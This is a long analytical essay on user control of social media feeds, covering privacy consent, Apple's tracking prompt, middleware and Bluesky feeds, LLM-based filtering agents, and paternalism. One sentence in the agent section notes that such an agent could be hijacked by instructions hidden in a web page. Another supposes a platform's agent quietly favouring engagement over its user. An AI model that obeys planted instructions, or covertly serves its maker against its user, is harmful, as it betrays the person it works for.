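Another problem is that the harm is hard to foresee when people decide to hand over their data, because it depends on what companies do with the data afterwards, including uses nobody has thought of yet. Solove writes in his later article that he has studied privacy for more than 25 years and still can't say with confidence whether he should use a smart doorbell.

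The third is that combined data can reveal more than each record does separately. Suppose a supermarket has a record that a customer stopped buying wine, a pharmacy has a record that she started buying folic acid, and a map app has a record that she visited a clinic. She might reasonably agree to each company's request for data, since each learns little. But anyone who combines the three records can guess that she is pregnant. No one asked her whether she wanted to reveal that, so improving the three separate notices would not have let her refuse.

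Solove proposes that consent should permit much less than it does now, and that companies should have duties that a click can't waive, including duties to be loyal to the people whose data they hold and to avoid unreasonable risks. He would not abolish consent, because some people happily trade data for discounts and a ban would override their choice. His proposal would relieve users of much of the work, but regulators would have to decide which risks are unreasonable, which is also difficult with addictive feeds.

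### One question from Apple

Apple showed that a simple choice can have large effects when, in April 2021, it began requiring iPhone apps to ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites. The prompt has two buttons, "Ask App Not to Track" and "Allow", and people have to tap one to continue. If they refuse, Apple withholds the phone's advertising identifier, a number that advertisers had used to recognize the same person in different apps.

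In the first weeks, the analytics firm Flurry reported that only about 4% of daily American users allowed tracking. Firms that counted only people who had seen a prompt reported shares several times higher. By any of these counts, many people refused. Meta told investors in February 2022 that Apple's changes would reduce its revenue that year by about $10 billion.

Apple's prompt avoided several problems with cookie banners. Apple wrote the question and designed the buttons, though the company that wanted the data could add a line of explanation. Refusing took one tap, and Apple could enforce at least part of the refusal itself, although apps can sometimes still recognize a phone by its combination of settings.

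The prompt was hardly neutral, though. Apple sells advertising too, so it had its own interest in how users answered. Its prompt for other companies' apps used the unwelcoming word "track", while a separate prompt for its own advertising used the phrase "personalized ads". In March 2025 the French competition authority fined Apple €150 million over how it had implemented the system. The authority found the rules needlessly burdensome for other companies' apps but had no objection to the aim of protecting privacy.

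### Signals that a browser sends for the user

People would face fewer decisions if they could decide once and have their software tell every website. An early system, the Platform for Privacy Preferences, let browsers read a site's policy in a standard machine-readable format and compare it with the user's preferences. Microsoft built it into its browsers, but McDonald and Cranor found that most users never became familiar with it. Nouwens and colleagues add that website owners found it too complex and that no regulator pushed for it.

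Its simpler successor, Do Not Track, added a single request not to be tracked to every page visit. Browsers began to offer it around 2011, but websites had no legal duty to obey, and most ignored it. When Microsoft turned it on by default in 2012, advertisers objected that the request no longer expressed the user's choice. The group working on a standard closed in 2019 without getting it widely adopted.

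Global Privacy Control, introduced in 2020, works in much the same way for the user but is legally enforceable in some places. California requires businesses to treat the signal as a valid request not to sell or share personal data. In 2022 the cosmetics retailer Sephora paid $1.2 million to settle a case partly about its failure to do so. By the start of 2026 about a dozen states had laws requiring companies to honour such signals.

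The remaining obstacle was getting people to send an opt-out signal, because Chrome and Safari had no built-in setting for it. A California law passed in October 2025 requires browsers to include an easily found setting from January 2027. The signal does not stop a company from using what it learns about people on its own site, so it would do little to change a Facebook or TikTok feed.

The European Union has moved towards the same idea. In February 2025 the European Commission announced that it would withdraw a proposed privacy regulation that had been stuck since 2017. In November 2025 it proposed new cookie rules as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. Websites would have to let users refuse with a single click, then wait at least six months before asking again for the same purpose. Websites would later have to obey automated signals of users' choices, and the larger browser makers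 would have to provide those signals. The proposal exempts media companies from obeying them, on the grounds that these companies depend on advertising. The European Parliament and the member states must agree to the proposal before it can become law.

### How far the comparison with feeds holds

Choosing a feed is easier than managing privacy in some respects and much the same in others.

| | Privacy | Feeds |
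|---|---|---|
| When the user sees a result | Often years later or never | Often within minutes |
| Correcting a mistake | Hard once other companies have the data | Usually possible in the next session |
| What the user gains | Less risk of a harm that may never happen | Possibly a better feed today |
| Number of services | Hundreds of websites or more | A few apps, each with several feeds |
| Who usually designs the controls | The company that wants the data | The company that wants the attention |
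| What that company gains | More data if people accept | More viewing if people stay |

The first three differences weaken Solove's point about foresight. Someone who asks for more gardening content and gets it learns that the control works, while someone who rejects cookies may never notice any effect. This may be why people in the trial of Compass, the YouTube extension, kept revising their requests, while hardly anyone in Nouwens and colleagues' experiment went past the first page of a cookie banner.

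However, users still can't see the posts a feed leaves out, and slow effects, such as a change in the accounts they follow, are hard to notice. Users who judge posts one at a time can also miss their combined effect. A teenager who judged each video separately would have had no reason to object to any of the ones YouTube chose to space out.

The number of services is a smaller problem for feeds than for privacy, since a person might use six social apps, compared with the 1,462 sites in McDonald and Cranor's estimate. But each app may have separate controls for its home feed, short videos and comments, and the company can move those controls in any update.

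Feed controls most resemble privacy controls in who designs them and what the designer stands to gain. A platform that earns money from attention has the same kind of reason to hide a following feed as an advertising-funded site has to hide "reject all". If button design affected feed choices as much as it affected privacy choices, a small change to a button could influence which feed people choose more than most of the differences in taste that the choice is supposed to reveal.

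### Which lessons carry over

Regulators should therefore be careful with any count of how many people choose each feed. If 80% of Australians picked the personalized one, that would be their response to a particular screen. Platforms could randomly vary the order and prominence of the two buttons and report the results for each version. If the share choosing the personalized feed barely changed between versions, it would be much better evidence of what people want.

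Someone other than the platform should also write the question, or the platform should at least have to use a design it can't alter. Apple's prompt shows how much this can achieve, but also that whoever writes the question needs oversight. An independent regulator would be better suited to write it than a phone maker that sells advertising.

A single signal could also work for feeds. A phone setting could signal every app to open on a feed without profiling, which the largest platforms in Europe already have to offer. But Do Not Track failed because nobody was required to obey it, and Articles 27 and 38 of the Digital Services Act don't require platforms to follow this kind of signal. It would also suit only choices that mean the same thing on every app, such as "no profiling". A request for "fewer quarrels" would depend on how each platform defined a quarrel.

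The failure of privacy policies is no reason to stop publishing how a feed works. *Notice After Notice-and-Consent*, by Daniel Susser, argues that disclosure is worth keeping even where consent fails, because it is one of the few established tools for transparency. Hardly any X users will study the weights in the site's ranking formula, but a few outsiders did, and they could show everyone else how much copying a post's link counts in the ranking.

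Solove's objection to consent as a source of legitimacy applies most strongly when a feed harms its users. A platform could cite an unused setting as proof that users accepted what the feed did to them, and so shift responsibility onto them. But an unused setting proves little about acceptance, as the 0.5% opt-out rate among bank customers illustrates.

The control paradox applies more directly to feeds, because asking for a better feed can disclose something private. A person who types "no gambling videos, I'm trying to stop" has told the company about a possible addiction. On Threads, a Dear Algo request is a public post. People may type such things more freely because the box makes them feel in control, but it only lets them control what they see, not what the company does with the request. A law that requires these boxes could also bar companies from using the requests for anything other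 than the feed, including advertising.

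## Who does the work of controlling a feed

People who call user control a burden may mean that it takes time and attention, that it favours people with skill and leisure, or that it lets a company blame users for a feed the company built. Each complaint needs a different remedy. A simpler settings page saves time but doesn't help people who never open it. Even if a control took no time or skill, the company could still say that users had got what they asked for.

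### Time and attention

The time it takes to control a feed depends on how many settings a person manages and how often they check them. The figures below are invented for illustration, with each check taking one minute.

| User | Services | Feeds per service | Settings per feed | Checks a year | Hours a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casual | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.4 |
| Careful | 6 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4.8 |
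| Very careful | 6 | 3 | 4 | 12 | 14.4 |

Even the last figure is much smaller than the 244 hours a year that McDonald and Cranor estimated for reading privacy policies. But people mostly open these apps for entertainment. *Middleware for Feed Recommendation in Practice* (Zhou, Wang and Zhang, 2026) points out that configuring a feed fits badly with that, especially for users who can't say clearly what they want.

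Users do much of the work of controlling a feed outside the settings page. For *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025), Li, Kuo and colleagues interviewed 34 people in China who used Xiaohongshu, Douyin and similar apps. To change their recommendations, 21 had marked posts "Not interested", 20 had deliberately skipped or ignored posts, and 19 had run searches. Twelve had stopped using an app or switched to another when the feed became stale. One talked loudly about certain topics, hoping the app was listening.

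Li and colleagues use the term "intentional implicit feedback" for ordinary behaviour that users perform as a signal. Participants mostly relied on it when they wanted more variety, and used buttons to get rid of offensive or low-quality posts. One participant avoided "Not interested" for fear that it would keep a post from other people who needed it.

These habits make it harder to separate stated from revealed preference. A person who skips videos they enjoy, hoping for something different, is giving an instruction, but the system may record a dislike. Participants also had to repeat their instructions. After watching one long video to the end, a woman had to mark related posts "Not interested" several times to undo the effect. Another participant said of the button, "It's not a one-time solution," and thought the platform was testing whether she would notice small reductions.

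Three participants had turned personalization off on Xiaohongshu, and all three turned it back on because the feed had become much less relevant. For one of them, turning it off had added work, and they came to see personalization as a way to save time. We can't tell from this study how common these experiences are, because it recruited active users and 25 of the 34 participants were aged 18 to 25.

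### Skill and leisure

In *Recommender Systems and Algorithmic Hate*, Smith, Jayne and Burke (2022) write that understanding how algorithms affect what people see is a skill, and that unequal skill is part of the digital divide. Their review doesn't measure who uses feed controls or who benefits. Li's interviews suggest one way unequal skill could arise. A participant who posted her own content noticed which tags made her posts more visible, then searched for those tags to find better posts to read. People who only scroll have fewer chances to learn how tags affect visibility.

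Skill does not make up for a lack of time or interest. Most participants in Nouwens and colleagues' experiment were well educated, but they rarely went past the first page of a cookie banner. People can also know how a control works without knowing which news outlets to trust.

A control that helps only some users leaves the others no worse off, unless the company treats it as a reason not to improve the default feed. In that case, people without the time or skill to use the control get a worse feed than they would have had if the control didn't exist.

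### Hartzog's case against idealising control

Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor, once argued for giving people more control over their personal data. In *The Case Against Idealising Control* (2018), he gives three reasons for changing his mind.

He calls control *illusory* because companies design the options. He compares this to asking his children whether they want to go to the park or the movies. The choice makes them feel empowered and lets him avoid a trip to the pet store and a conversation about a puppy. Control is *overwhelming* because too many services ask for decisions, as Solove also argues, and some apps repeat a request until people give in. It is *myopic* because millions of separate choices may not add up to a good result for everyone, and the ideal of control does not define what a system should achieve. When something goes wrong, the usual response is to add more controls.

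Like Solove, Hartzog wants companies to have duties, including loyalty, that protect people whatever they choose. Lawmakers could also ban some data collection and require deletion. He would keep people's rights to access and delete their data, and he thinks privacy dashboards can help under the right regulations. IAI News' *The Dark Side of Control* similarly treats control as a scarce resource to save for where it works best. The argument is therefore mainly against substituting user control for duties on firms.

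The argument applies to feeds with some changes. Companies design default feeds as well as menus, so the first reason supports supervising how menus are designed rather than abolishing them. The second reason supports having fewer controls that cover more. The third counts against control itself, because a control that works perfectly can still give people feeds that are bad for others.

People's tastes in what to watch and read plainly differ, which also makes the case for user control stronger for feeds than for privacy. Hartzog asks whether people's privacy preferences really vary or only appear to because the risks are nearly impossible to assess. A platform can't learn from a duty of loyalty which of its users want gardening videos, though the duty could require it to do more of the work of finding out.

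### Letting someone else rank the feed

The main reply to complaints that controlling a feed takes time and skill is that users could delegate the work. In 2020 a Stanford working group led by the political scientist Francis Fukuyama proposed third-party ranking, which it called middleware. Platforms would open their systems to outside companies, and users would choose among those companies' content filters (ProMarket, 2020). In *The Future of Platform Power*, Keller imagines users choosing a child-friendly version of Facebook from Disney, or adding a trusted news organization's fact checks to Google News.

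The group was mainly concerned with political power. In Stanford HAI's *Middleware Could Give Consumers Choices Over What They See Online*, Fukuyama said that big companies had neither the capacity nor the legitimacy to decide which information to amplify. Middleware would spread that power among many providers, even if none of them chose better posts.

Bluesky has had third-party feeds since 2023, and the technical side is simple. When someone opens a third-party feed, Bluesky sends that person's identifier to the feed's server, which returns a ranked list of posts for Bluesky to display. *Paper Skygest* (2026) describes a feed that uses this process to show posts about academic papers from accounts the user follows.

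Controlling a feed is harder without the platform's help. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) used a browser extension that intercepted the first 30 to 50 posts from Facebook, X or Reddit and sent them to an outside server for re-ranking. Over six months, 9,386 people received either the platform's own ranking or one of five alternatives meant to promote constructive or informative content. The extension couldn't change what people saw in phone apps, where most social media use happens.

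On average, the alternative rankings slightly reduced hostility between political camps, by 0.027 standard deviations, and slightly lowered a measure of users' experience, by 0.038. This shows that an outside provider can achieve its own goal while making the feed a little worse for the person reading it. Participants had not chosen these rankings, so the result isn't evidence against letting people choose.

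### What Bluesky's feeds show

Zhou and colleagues analysed 88,302 Bluesky feeds and interviewed 24 people who had made feeds and two who had built tools for making them. About 44% of the feeds had no subscribers. The median for the rest was three, and only 121 had more than 1,000. Bluesky doesn't publish who reads a feed, so the researchers counted the people who had liked it as its subscribers. Actual readership may be higher.

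Delegation lets a few skilled people do the work for many who lack the skill. About 42,000 people, roughly one account in a thousand, had made all these feeds, and the most popular feed had 50,757 subscribers. But users still have to find a suitable feed. One creator complained that Bluesky showed new users the same top feeds as two years earlier, and another had sent thousands of messages telling people about feeds.

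By September 2026 the most liked feed was a personalized one called "For You". Some users evidently want an outside provider to work out their interests for them, as the big platforms do.

Unpaid hobbyists run most of the feeds, many of which only match keywords, and funding is a problem. The developer of one tool, which hosts thousands of feeds, said that donations from about 150 supporters no longer covered server costs. The creator of one of the largest news feeds estimated earning $2,000 to $3,000 from advertisements in a year.

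A feed creator who sells advertising has the same reason as the platforms to hold people's attention. Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Bringing Better Feeds to Life* responds that followers can drop a feed with too many advertisements without leaving the network. That is an advantage over Facebook, but it protects people only from faults they notice, and they may keep a feed whose only fault is that it is hard to stop scrolling.

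The privacy objection is weaker on Bluesky than elsewhere, because posts there are public. On Facebook, an outside provider would need to read posts that people had shared only with friends. The user might agree to this, but the friends would have had no say.

A third objection is that a few companies could capture the system. In *Shaping the Future of Social Media with Middleware*, Hogg, DiResta and colleagues (2024) acknowledge that middleware depends on platforms' cooperation, and note that X has become less open. Even Bluesky decides how prominently to display outside feeds, and its own Discover feed has long had data on clicks and views that other feeds lacked. One creator told Zhou and colleagues that Bluesky had recently begun to share such data. Sharing it makes competition fairer, but also gives more companies a record of what people do. A provider that relies on that record will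 run into the problem of mistaking engagement for what users want, which Kleinberg and colleagues describe.

When users delegate control of their feeds, a platform could still shift blame by telling an unhappy user to complain to the provider they chose, who may be a volunteer with no budget and no legal duties to that user.

### An agent that filters for one person

Users could have software that ranks content for them individually, instead of choosing a provider with a fixed ranking. *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents* (Lazar, Thorburn and colleagues, 2024) proposes building this software around a language model.

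Such an agent would keep a record of what it had already shown the user and a description of their preferences and values in ordinary language, which they could read and edit. It would collect items from a platform or by browsing the web, then rank them by how well they match the description. For example, someone who checks X only for news of AI research could have the agent search preprint servers and specialist forums instead, and see the results in one list.

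A conventional recommender learns about a post largely from how people react to it, so it needs to observe many people. A language model can assess the post's content directly. Lazar and colleagues argue that this would let small companies, or even individuals, run good recommenders without mass surveillance. Users could also ask why they were seeing a post and correct the answer.

According to the paper, the burden on users has no easy solution. An agent that asks too many questions will annoy people who wanted to relax, but if it asks too few, it has to guess what to show them. An agent may still have an advantage over a settings page, because it could help people describe what they want, as the interviewers did in the feed elicitation study.

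Whose interests the agent serves depends on who builds it and how they make money. Lazar writes in *Lecture II* (2024) that agents could in principle work only for their users, but that the platforms they threaten are the most likely to build them. In *Frontier AI Ethics* (2024), Lazar also expects platforms to stop independent agents from browsing their sites. A platform's own agent could do everything the user asked and still, when two posts fit the request equally well, choose the one more likely to keep people watching.

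An independent agent would still pose some risks. It would hold a description of its user more revealing than most click histories. Someone could also hijack it by hiding instructions in a web page, and Lazar and colleagues say no language-model system was immune to this in 2025. They think the threat is serious but not clearly worse than what people face now.

### Better defaults and year-long comparisons

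Someone who never picks a provider or talks to an agent still gets the default feed. Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds* (2025) would make platforms responsible for improving it. The version for policymakers worldwide would require platforms to optimize every user's feed for long-term value by default, offer accessible controls, and honour the preferences people set. The American version would require such a default only for minors, while adults would get a choice of recommenders, at least one of which must serve long-term value.

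To check the results, platforms would continuously run "holdout" experiments lasting at least a year, in which they exempt a group of users from changes to the ranking and compare them with everyone else. An independent auditor would examine the findings, and the platforms would publish them in aggregate.

The length of a test matters because early results can mislead. *Bringing Better Feeds to Life* gives the example of a company that cuts back on annoying notifications. Use may fall at first, so the change would look like a failure in a short test, even though over several months it could make people more satisfied and more likely to stay. Platforms may run thousands of short tests a year, but most have no holdout group that lasts longer than a quarter.

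A holdout can also mislead if a company reports only how many people keep using the app, because a more habit-forming feed may then look like an improvement. The comparison also misses some of the new ranking's effect on the whole network, because people in the holdout group still see posts by authors who have adapted to that ranking. Stray and colleagues note a similar limit in their experiment, which could not measure what would happen if a platform changed everyone's feed.

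Unlike delegation, this approach helps people who do nothing, and it keeps responsibility with the company. But it leaves the company in charge of the ranking, the power Fukuyama's group wanted to dilute. The two approaches are compatible, since a platform could improve its default and still let people choose an outside provider.

Lawmakers may find user choice easier to accept than a duty to improve the default. The Knight-Georgetown Institute welcomed the transparency and user choice provisions in HB 171, an American bill, but urged legislators to add better defaults and year-long holdouts.

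"Long-term value" also needs a definition a company can apply. Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds Model Bill* (2025) separates engagement data from "high-value data", which covers information that users provide and predictions based on their survey answers. Whoever writes the survey questions will therefore decide much of what "value" means.

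## Consumer sovereignty and paternalism in choosing what to optimize

Before a platform can optimize for value, someone has to decide what counts as value. Under the control argument, users decide, because its sixth premise is that what users want is the right target. Economists call this idea consumer sovereignty, the principle that consumers' choices should determine what gets supplied. The usual opposing view is paternalism, which means overriding or steering people's choices for their own good.

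### Hutt's sovereign consumer

The economist William Harold Hutt popularized the term "consumer sovereignty" in his 1936 book *Economists and the Public*. His definition, quoted in Desmarais-Tremblay's *W. H. Hutt and the Conceptualization of Consumers' Sovereignty*, is in essence that consumers are sovereign if they keep the power that comes from demanding or refusing goods and don't hand it to political institutions. Hutt meant this as an ideal for judging economic systems, but the term is also used descriptively. The encyclopedia entry *Consumer Sovereignty* distinguishes the claim that production responds to consumers' wants from the claim that it should.

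Economists of the time often compared buying to voting. In 1905 the American economist Frank Fetter described the market as a democracy "where every penny gives a right of vote", and Hutt built on the comparison.

Hutt thought a free society had to tolerate "tastes of which we are unable to approve", but he did not assume that consumers know what is best for them. He accepted that other people mould our tastes, doubted the social value of persuasive advertising and deplored the "appalling taste of today". Persky (1993), in *Retrospectives*, explains that Hutt was concerned with who should hold power in a free society and cared little about maximizing consumers' welfare.

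Unlike consumers in Hutt's market, users of a free social media platform don't pay for it; advertisers do. Users vote only with their attention, and the company decides how much each kind of attention counts. Refusing is also harder. A shopper who dislikes one loaf can buy another, but the students in Bursztyn and colleagues' study would have needed to be paid to leave TikTok while everyone else stayed. Hutt thought consumers could be sovereign only if producers had to compete, and he wanted a strong state to make sure they did. By that standard, clicking does not make people sovereign over a network they can't easily leave.

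### Two claims to the same principle

Consumer sovereignty, the principle that companies should follow people's choices, cannot settle the dispute between engagement ranking and explicit user control because it doesn't specify which actions count as choices. Defenders of engagement ranking can argue that it already follows consumers' choices, since every view is a choice to see more of the same, while defenders of explicit control can argue that an instruction expresses a choice much more clearly.

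A purchase is a good model of choice because the buyer makes it knowingly and gives something up for it. Watching a video takes time, but the viewer may not have decided to watch it. Ticking "documentaries" is a deliberate instruction, but the user gives up nothing by doing it. People who rely on viewing data and people who rely on stated preferences can therefore each point to something missing from the other's evidence.

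Engagement metrics can also count objections as demand. Petrova (2026), in *Social media algorithms on X promote content that conflicts with your values*, reports on a study that found X's algorithm favours posts that conflict with users' stated values, especially for left-leaning users. The researchers suggest that people argue with posts they dislike and then get more of them. X's August weights favoured this pattern because a reply counted for much more than a like.

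Most people give no instructions, which is the weakness of explicit control. A platform that obeys instructions still needs some basis for ranking posts for these people, and for deciding the many things that other users' instructions don't cover.

### Weak, strong and libertarian paternalism

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill imagined a man about to cross a bridge without knowing that it is unsafe. If there is no time to warn him, Mill argued, a bystander may pull him back, because the man does not want to fall into the river. The philosopher Joel Feinberg called this weak paternalism. It allows interference only when people are not choosing voluntarily, for example because they are misinformed, very young or too ill to decide, or for as long as it takes to find out whether their choice is voluntary. Strong paternalism also allows interference with informed and voluntary choices.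 It would be strong paternalism to keep holding the man back if he knew the bridge was unsafe and still wanted to cross.

The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposed a third kind, libertarian paternalism, in 2003 and popularized it in *Nudge* (2008). It steers people but leaves them free to choose otherwise. In their best-known example, a cafeteria manager has to put some food first in the line, and people take more of whatever they reach first. The manager may as well put the fruit first, since anyone who wants cake can still take it.

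The example suits feeds unusually well, because a ranking has to put something first. Even a chronological feed favours people who post often. Turning autoplay off by default, as the European Commission wants Meta to do, is libertarian paternalism if adults can turn it back on. Making the ranking less engagement-oriented for everyone would be closer to strong paternalism if users had no way to ask for the old one. (If the purpose were to protect other people, it would not be paternalism at all.)

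### The case for leaving the choice to users

The usual argument for consumer sovereignty starts from the claim that people know their own interests best. Users do know more about their circumstances than anyone else does, including things a platform can't observe, such as whether they are passing time in a waiting room or should be asleep. But they don't always act on what they know. Many report wasting time on feeds in ways they regret, and some pay for help to stop.

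The argument also depends on the claim that nobody else can be trusted to do better. That claim can hold even if users choose badly, because it only compares them with the alternatives. Platforms profit from attention, and a state can put its own priorities into a ranking, as China's rules do. Researchers with no such interests can also misjudge what people will like, as some did with rankings tested in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge.

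However, distrusting planners doesn't remove them from the process, because somebody has to write the default, even if it is just a list of recent posts. Users may also have good reason to trust an outsider on one question and not on another. For example, a doctor may know what an endless run of diet videos can do to a teenager without knowing which music the teenager should hear.

The last part of the argument, and the closest to Hutt's own reason, is that being overruled is itself a harm, even to someone who was wrong. This applies most strongly when a platform ignores an explicit request, such as one for no gambling videos. It applies less when the platform demotes a type of video that someone keeps watching, and not at all when it changes a default that nobody chose. It therefore supports explicit control more strongly than it supports engagement ranking.

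It also does not settle how serious the harm is. Most people would more readily accept being overruled about a diet video than about which political party's posts they may see.

### Wants that conflict and wants that the feed creates

Consumer sovereignty is hard to apply to someone whose choices conflict. A person may reject videos of quarrels in the morning and watch them at night. A platform that tries to follow the user still has to decide whether the earlier choice, the later one or the more frequent one counts.

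The feed may also have produced the wants it satisfies. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the social theorist Jon Elster used the term adaptive preferences for wants that people adjust, without noticing, to what they can get. The fox in the fable does this when he decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Elster asked why satisfying people's wants should justify an arrangement that shaped those wants.

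The table gives an invented example of two feeds rated out of ten. The calm feed doesn't change a user's tastes, while the quarrelsome one gradually does.

| Feed | Rating by a new user | Rating by the same user after a year on that feed |
|---|---|---|
| Calm | 7 | 7 |
| Quarrelsome | 4 | 8 |

A company would conclude that the quarrelsome feed was better if it surveyed long-standing users, and worse if it surveyed new ones. This can happen even if every user answers accurately, so better survey questions would not remove the problem.

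Nobody knows how often feeds change people's tastes in this way. In *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*, Stray and colleagues report that preferences drifted towards greater polarization in several simulations built in different ways. The evidence from real people is mixed. Stray and colleagues add that a system trained to maximize engagement over long periods might learn to make its users more predictable.

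Hutt's colleague Frederic Benham answered worries of this kind by writing that a monarch whose servants advise and cajole him is still a monarch. All tastes come from somewhere, and someone who learned to love opera from a parent does love it. Elster could agree, since he distinguished adaptation from deliberate attempts to change one's own wants. A feed is suspicious because the company that shapes the taste also profits from it and then cites it as a justification. A fair test would be to give people a long period on another feed and see whether the old preference survived.

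Sunstein raised a different objection in *Republic.com* (2001). He distinguished people's choices as consumers from their judgements as citizens. Someone may watch comedies every evening and still vote for public funding of serious broadcasting. Sunstein argued that democracy needs people to come across material they would not have chosen, and to share some experiences with people unlike themselves. A feed that gave everyone exactly what they asked for might provide neither, even if no one complained.

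Hutt thought that voters' sovereignty and consumers' sovereignty complemented each other. The TikTok study suggests that the two can conflict, since many students used the app but would have paid for everyone, including themselves, to leave it. The students answered differently when the question was about the whole group, although they were not voting on a law.

### Whether there is a true preference to find

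Thaler and Sunstein want planners to make people better off "as judged by themselves", rather than by the planners' own tastes. They mean the judgment people would make with full information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, the reflective part of the user has much the same role.

The economist Robert Sugden doubts that people have a rational inner self whose preferences could be consulted. In *Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent* (2016), Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Sugden argue that behavioural economists picture a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell, and that psychology gives no reason to believe in this agent. Suppose a woman takes cake when it comes first and fruit when fruit comes first. She may know every relevant fact and make no error of logic, so correcting errors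 would not reveal which one she truly prefers.

Sugden would drop the search for true preferences and keep consumer sovereignty. He thinks people have an interest in being able to get whatever they turn out to want, even if their wants change from day to day. A regulator who agreed would try to give users many rankings and an easy way to switch between them, without deciding which was best for them.

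This dispute is partly about facts. Sugden has questioned whether people who break their resolutions want anyone to steer them. Many participants in Allcott and colleagues' experiment limited their own phone use, so they evidently wanted some help. They had a view about which of their conflicting desires they should act on. But someone may be sure that she wants to spend less than an hour on an app and have no settled view about the best order for the 35 posts she sees there.

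Each side is probably right about different questions. It makes sense to look for users' considered preferences about a few large matters, such as total time, gambling or late-night notifications, but users may not have any about the fine detail of a ranking. If a platform claimed to have optimized a feed for its users' "true" preferences, it would be describing its own choices of survey question and model at least as much as the users.

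### Four requests

The positions are easier to compare when they have to answer particular requests. The table considers only the good of the person who asks.

| Request | Consumer sovereignty | Weak paternalism | Strong paternalism | Libertarian paternalism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An adult asks, on reflection, for the most compulsive feed available | Supply it | Check that the adult understands, then supply it | Refuse if the harm is serious | Supply it, but start everyone on a calmer feed |
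| A reader asks only for outrage about political opponents | Supply it | Supply it | Dilute or refuse it | Supply it, with other posts easy to reach |
| A 15-year-old asks for extreme diet videos | Supply them, unless the principle covers only adults | Refuse | Refuse | Steer towards other videos, but leave these available |
| A user asks the platform to enforce last month's resolution | Depends on which month's choice counts | Enforce it if the lapse looks impulsive | Enforce it if the resolution is wise | Enforce it, with a way out |

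A man in bed with a broken leg might want eight hours of distraction a day from a compulsive feed, knowing what such feeds do. Refusing him would be strong paternalism, and it is hard to see why a platform should know better. But the feed may weaken his ability to change his mind. Mill thought that people could not sell themselves into slavery, because a principle of freedom can't require that people be free to give up freedom altogether. A feed is far less serious than slavery, but the same reasoning supports giving him a visible way to turn it off and asking him again once his leg has healed.

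**The outrage feed.** Hutt's tolerance of bad taste applies if the only objection to a feed full of outrage is that it is bad for the reader. Weak paternalism also gives a platform little reason to refuse to provide such a feed, because an informed adult can enjoy being angry. To justify refusing, the platform needs a reason that concerns other people.

Mill exempted children from his harm principle, and a 15-year-old who asks for extreme diet videos may also be ill. Libertarian paternalism is inadequate for this case because it lets people opt out, and a determined teenager will find out how. Someone with an eating disorder is also least likely to accept a gentle suggestion.

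It is harder to decide how the platform should find out that a user is ill, because inferring a disease from someone's behaviour conflicts with privacy, as Stray and colleagues point out. A general limit for minors avoids the need for a diagnosis. Stray and colleagues also describe a method that trains the system to recommend a smaller share of "unhealthy" items to the users who receive the highest share. It improved results for the average user as well as for the worst affected.

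A limit like this will sometimes frustrate a teenager who wants the videos for a school project, but that seems acceptable. How to handle the same request from a 19-year-old is much less clear. Illness can impair an adult's choice too, but the platform would be acting on a guess about someone's mental health. It could stop recommending the videos unprompted and still let an adult search for them.

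Suppose a woman asks a recommender in October to show her no gambling videos until the new year, then tries to lift the ban in November. Enforcing the ban isn't paternalism in the usual sense, because she chose the restriction herself. On Sugden's view, however, she has as much authority to lift the ban in November as she had to request it in October.

A delay gives both sides most of what they want. If lifting the ban takes effect the next day, she can't act on an impulse at midnight, and she loses only one evening if she has really changed her mind. Most of the limits in Allcott and colleagues' experiment worked roughly this way. She could choose the length of the delay when she makes the resolution, so that the platform doesn't have to judge how weak her will is.

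In all four cases an explicit request deserves considerable weight, and the strongest reason to refuse it is doubt about whether the person is in a position to choose. The sixth premise therefore holds fairly well for informed adults whose choices affect only themselves.

### Harm to other people

Many choices about feeds also affect other people, and a user's satisfaction does not address those effects. The reader of the outrage feed may be delighted with it and treat their neighbours worse. In an example from Stray and colleagues, a recommender can send crowds to a once obscure place, where the residents may never have used the app. Most recommenders also learn from everyone's behaviour, so what one person watches affects what others see.

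Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues tested one such effect on X in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024). *Science* published the study in November 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*.

The researchers recruited American Democrats and Republicans in the summer of 2024, and 1,256 of them completed the experiment. A browser extension sent each person's "For you" feed to a server, where a language model scored the political posts for eight attitudes, including hostility to the other party, support for partisan violence, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to cooperation between the parties. A post counted as hostile if it expressed at least four of the eight. Before the ranking changed, hostile posts made up about a tenth of what people saw.

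After three days of normal use, the extension changed some participants' feeds for a week. In one experiment, it pushed hostile posts far down the feed for half of the 727 participants, which cut their exposure to those posts by 91%. In the other, with 529 participants, it added hostile posts that agreed with the reader's politics, which raised exposure by 23%. Each experiment had a control group with an unchanged feed. The table shows the differences from the control groups in points on 100-point scales.

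| Outcome | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth towards the other party, the day after the experiment | +2.11 | −2.48 |
| Warmth towards the other party, asked within the feed | +3.24 | −2.56 |
| Anger, asked within the feed | −5.05 | +5.13 |
| Sadness, asked within the feed | −3.68 | +4.38 |

All these effects are statistically significant, though the 95% confidence intervals for the first row barely exclude zero (0.15 to 4.06 and −4.79 to −0.17). Piccardi and colleagues compare the effects in that row to about three years of the long-term rise in American partisan hostility. The changes in anger and sadness had faded by the final survey. The study found no significant effect on time spent, likes or reposts.

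The participants all used X on a computer and already saw some politics there, and two-thirds were Democrats. The study can't show whether the change in warmth lasts. A small change in how people feel about the other party also falls short of harm to anyone. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, Stray and colleagues found a similar 1.5-point shift in the gap between people's feelings about the two parties, but no significant change in their support for partisan violence or empathy for the other side.

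People's own posts provide better evidence that harm spreads. In *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, Stalinski and co-authors used a browser extension to hide toxic content on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for six weeks. The participants' own posts became less toxic, so other people benefited from a change to a feed they never saw. The participants also spent less time on those platforms and more on others, so any measure based on engagement would have counted them as less satisfied.

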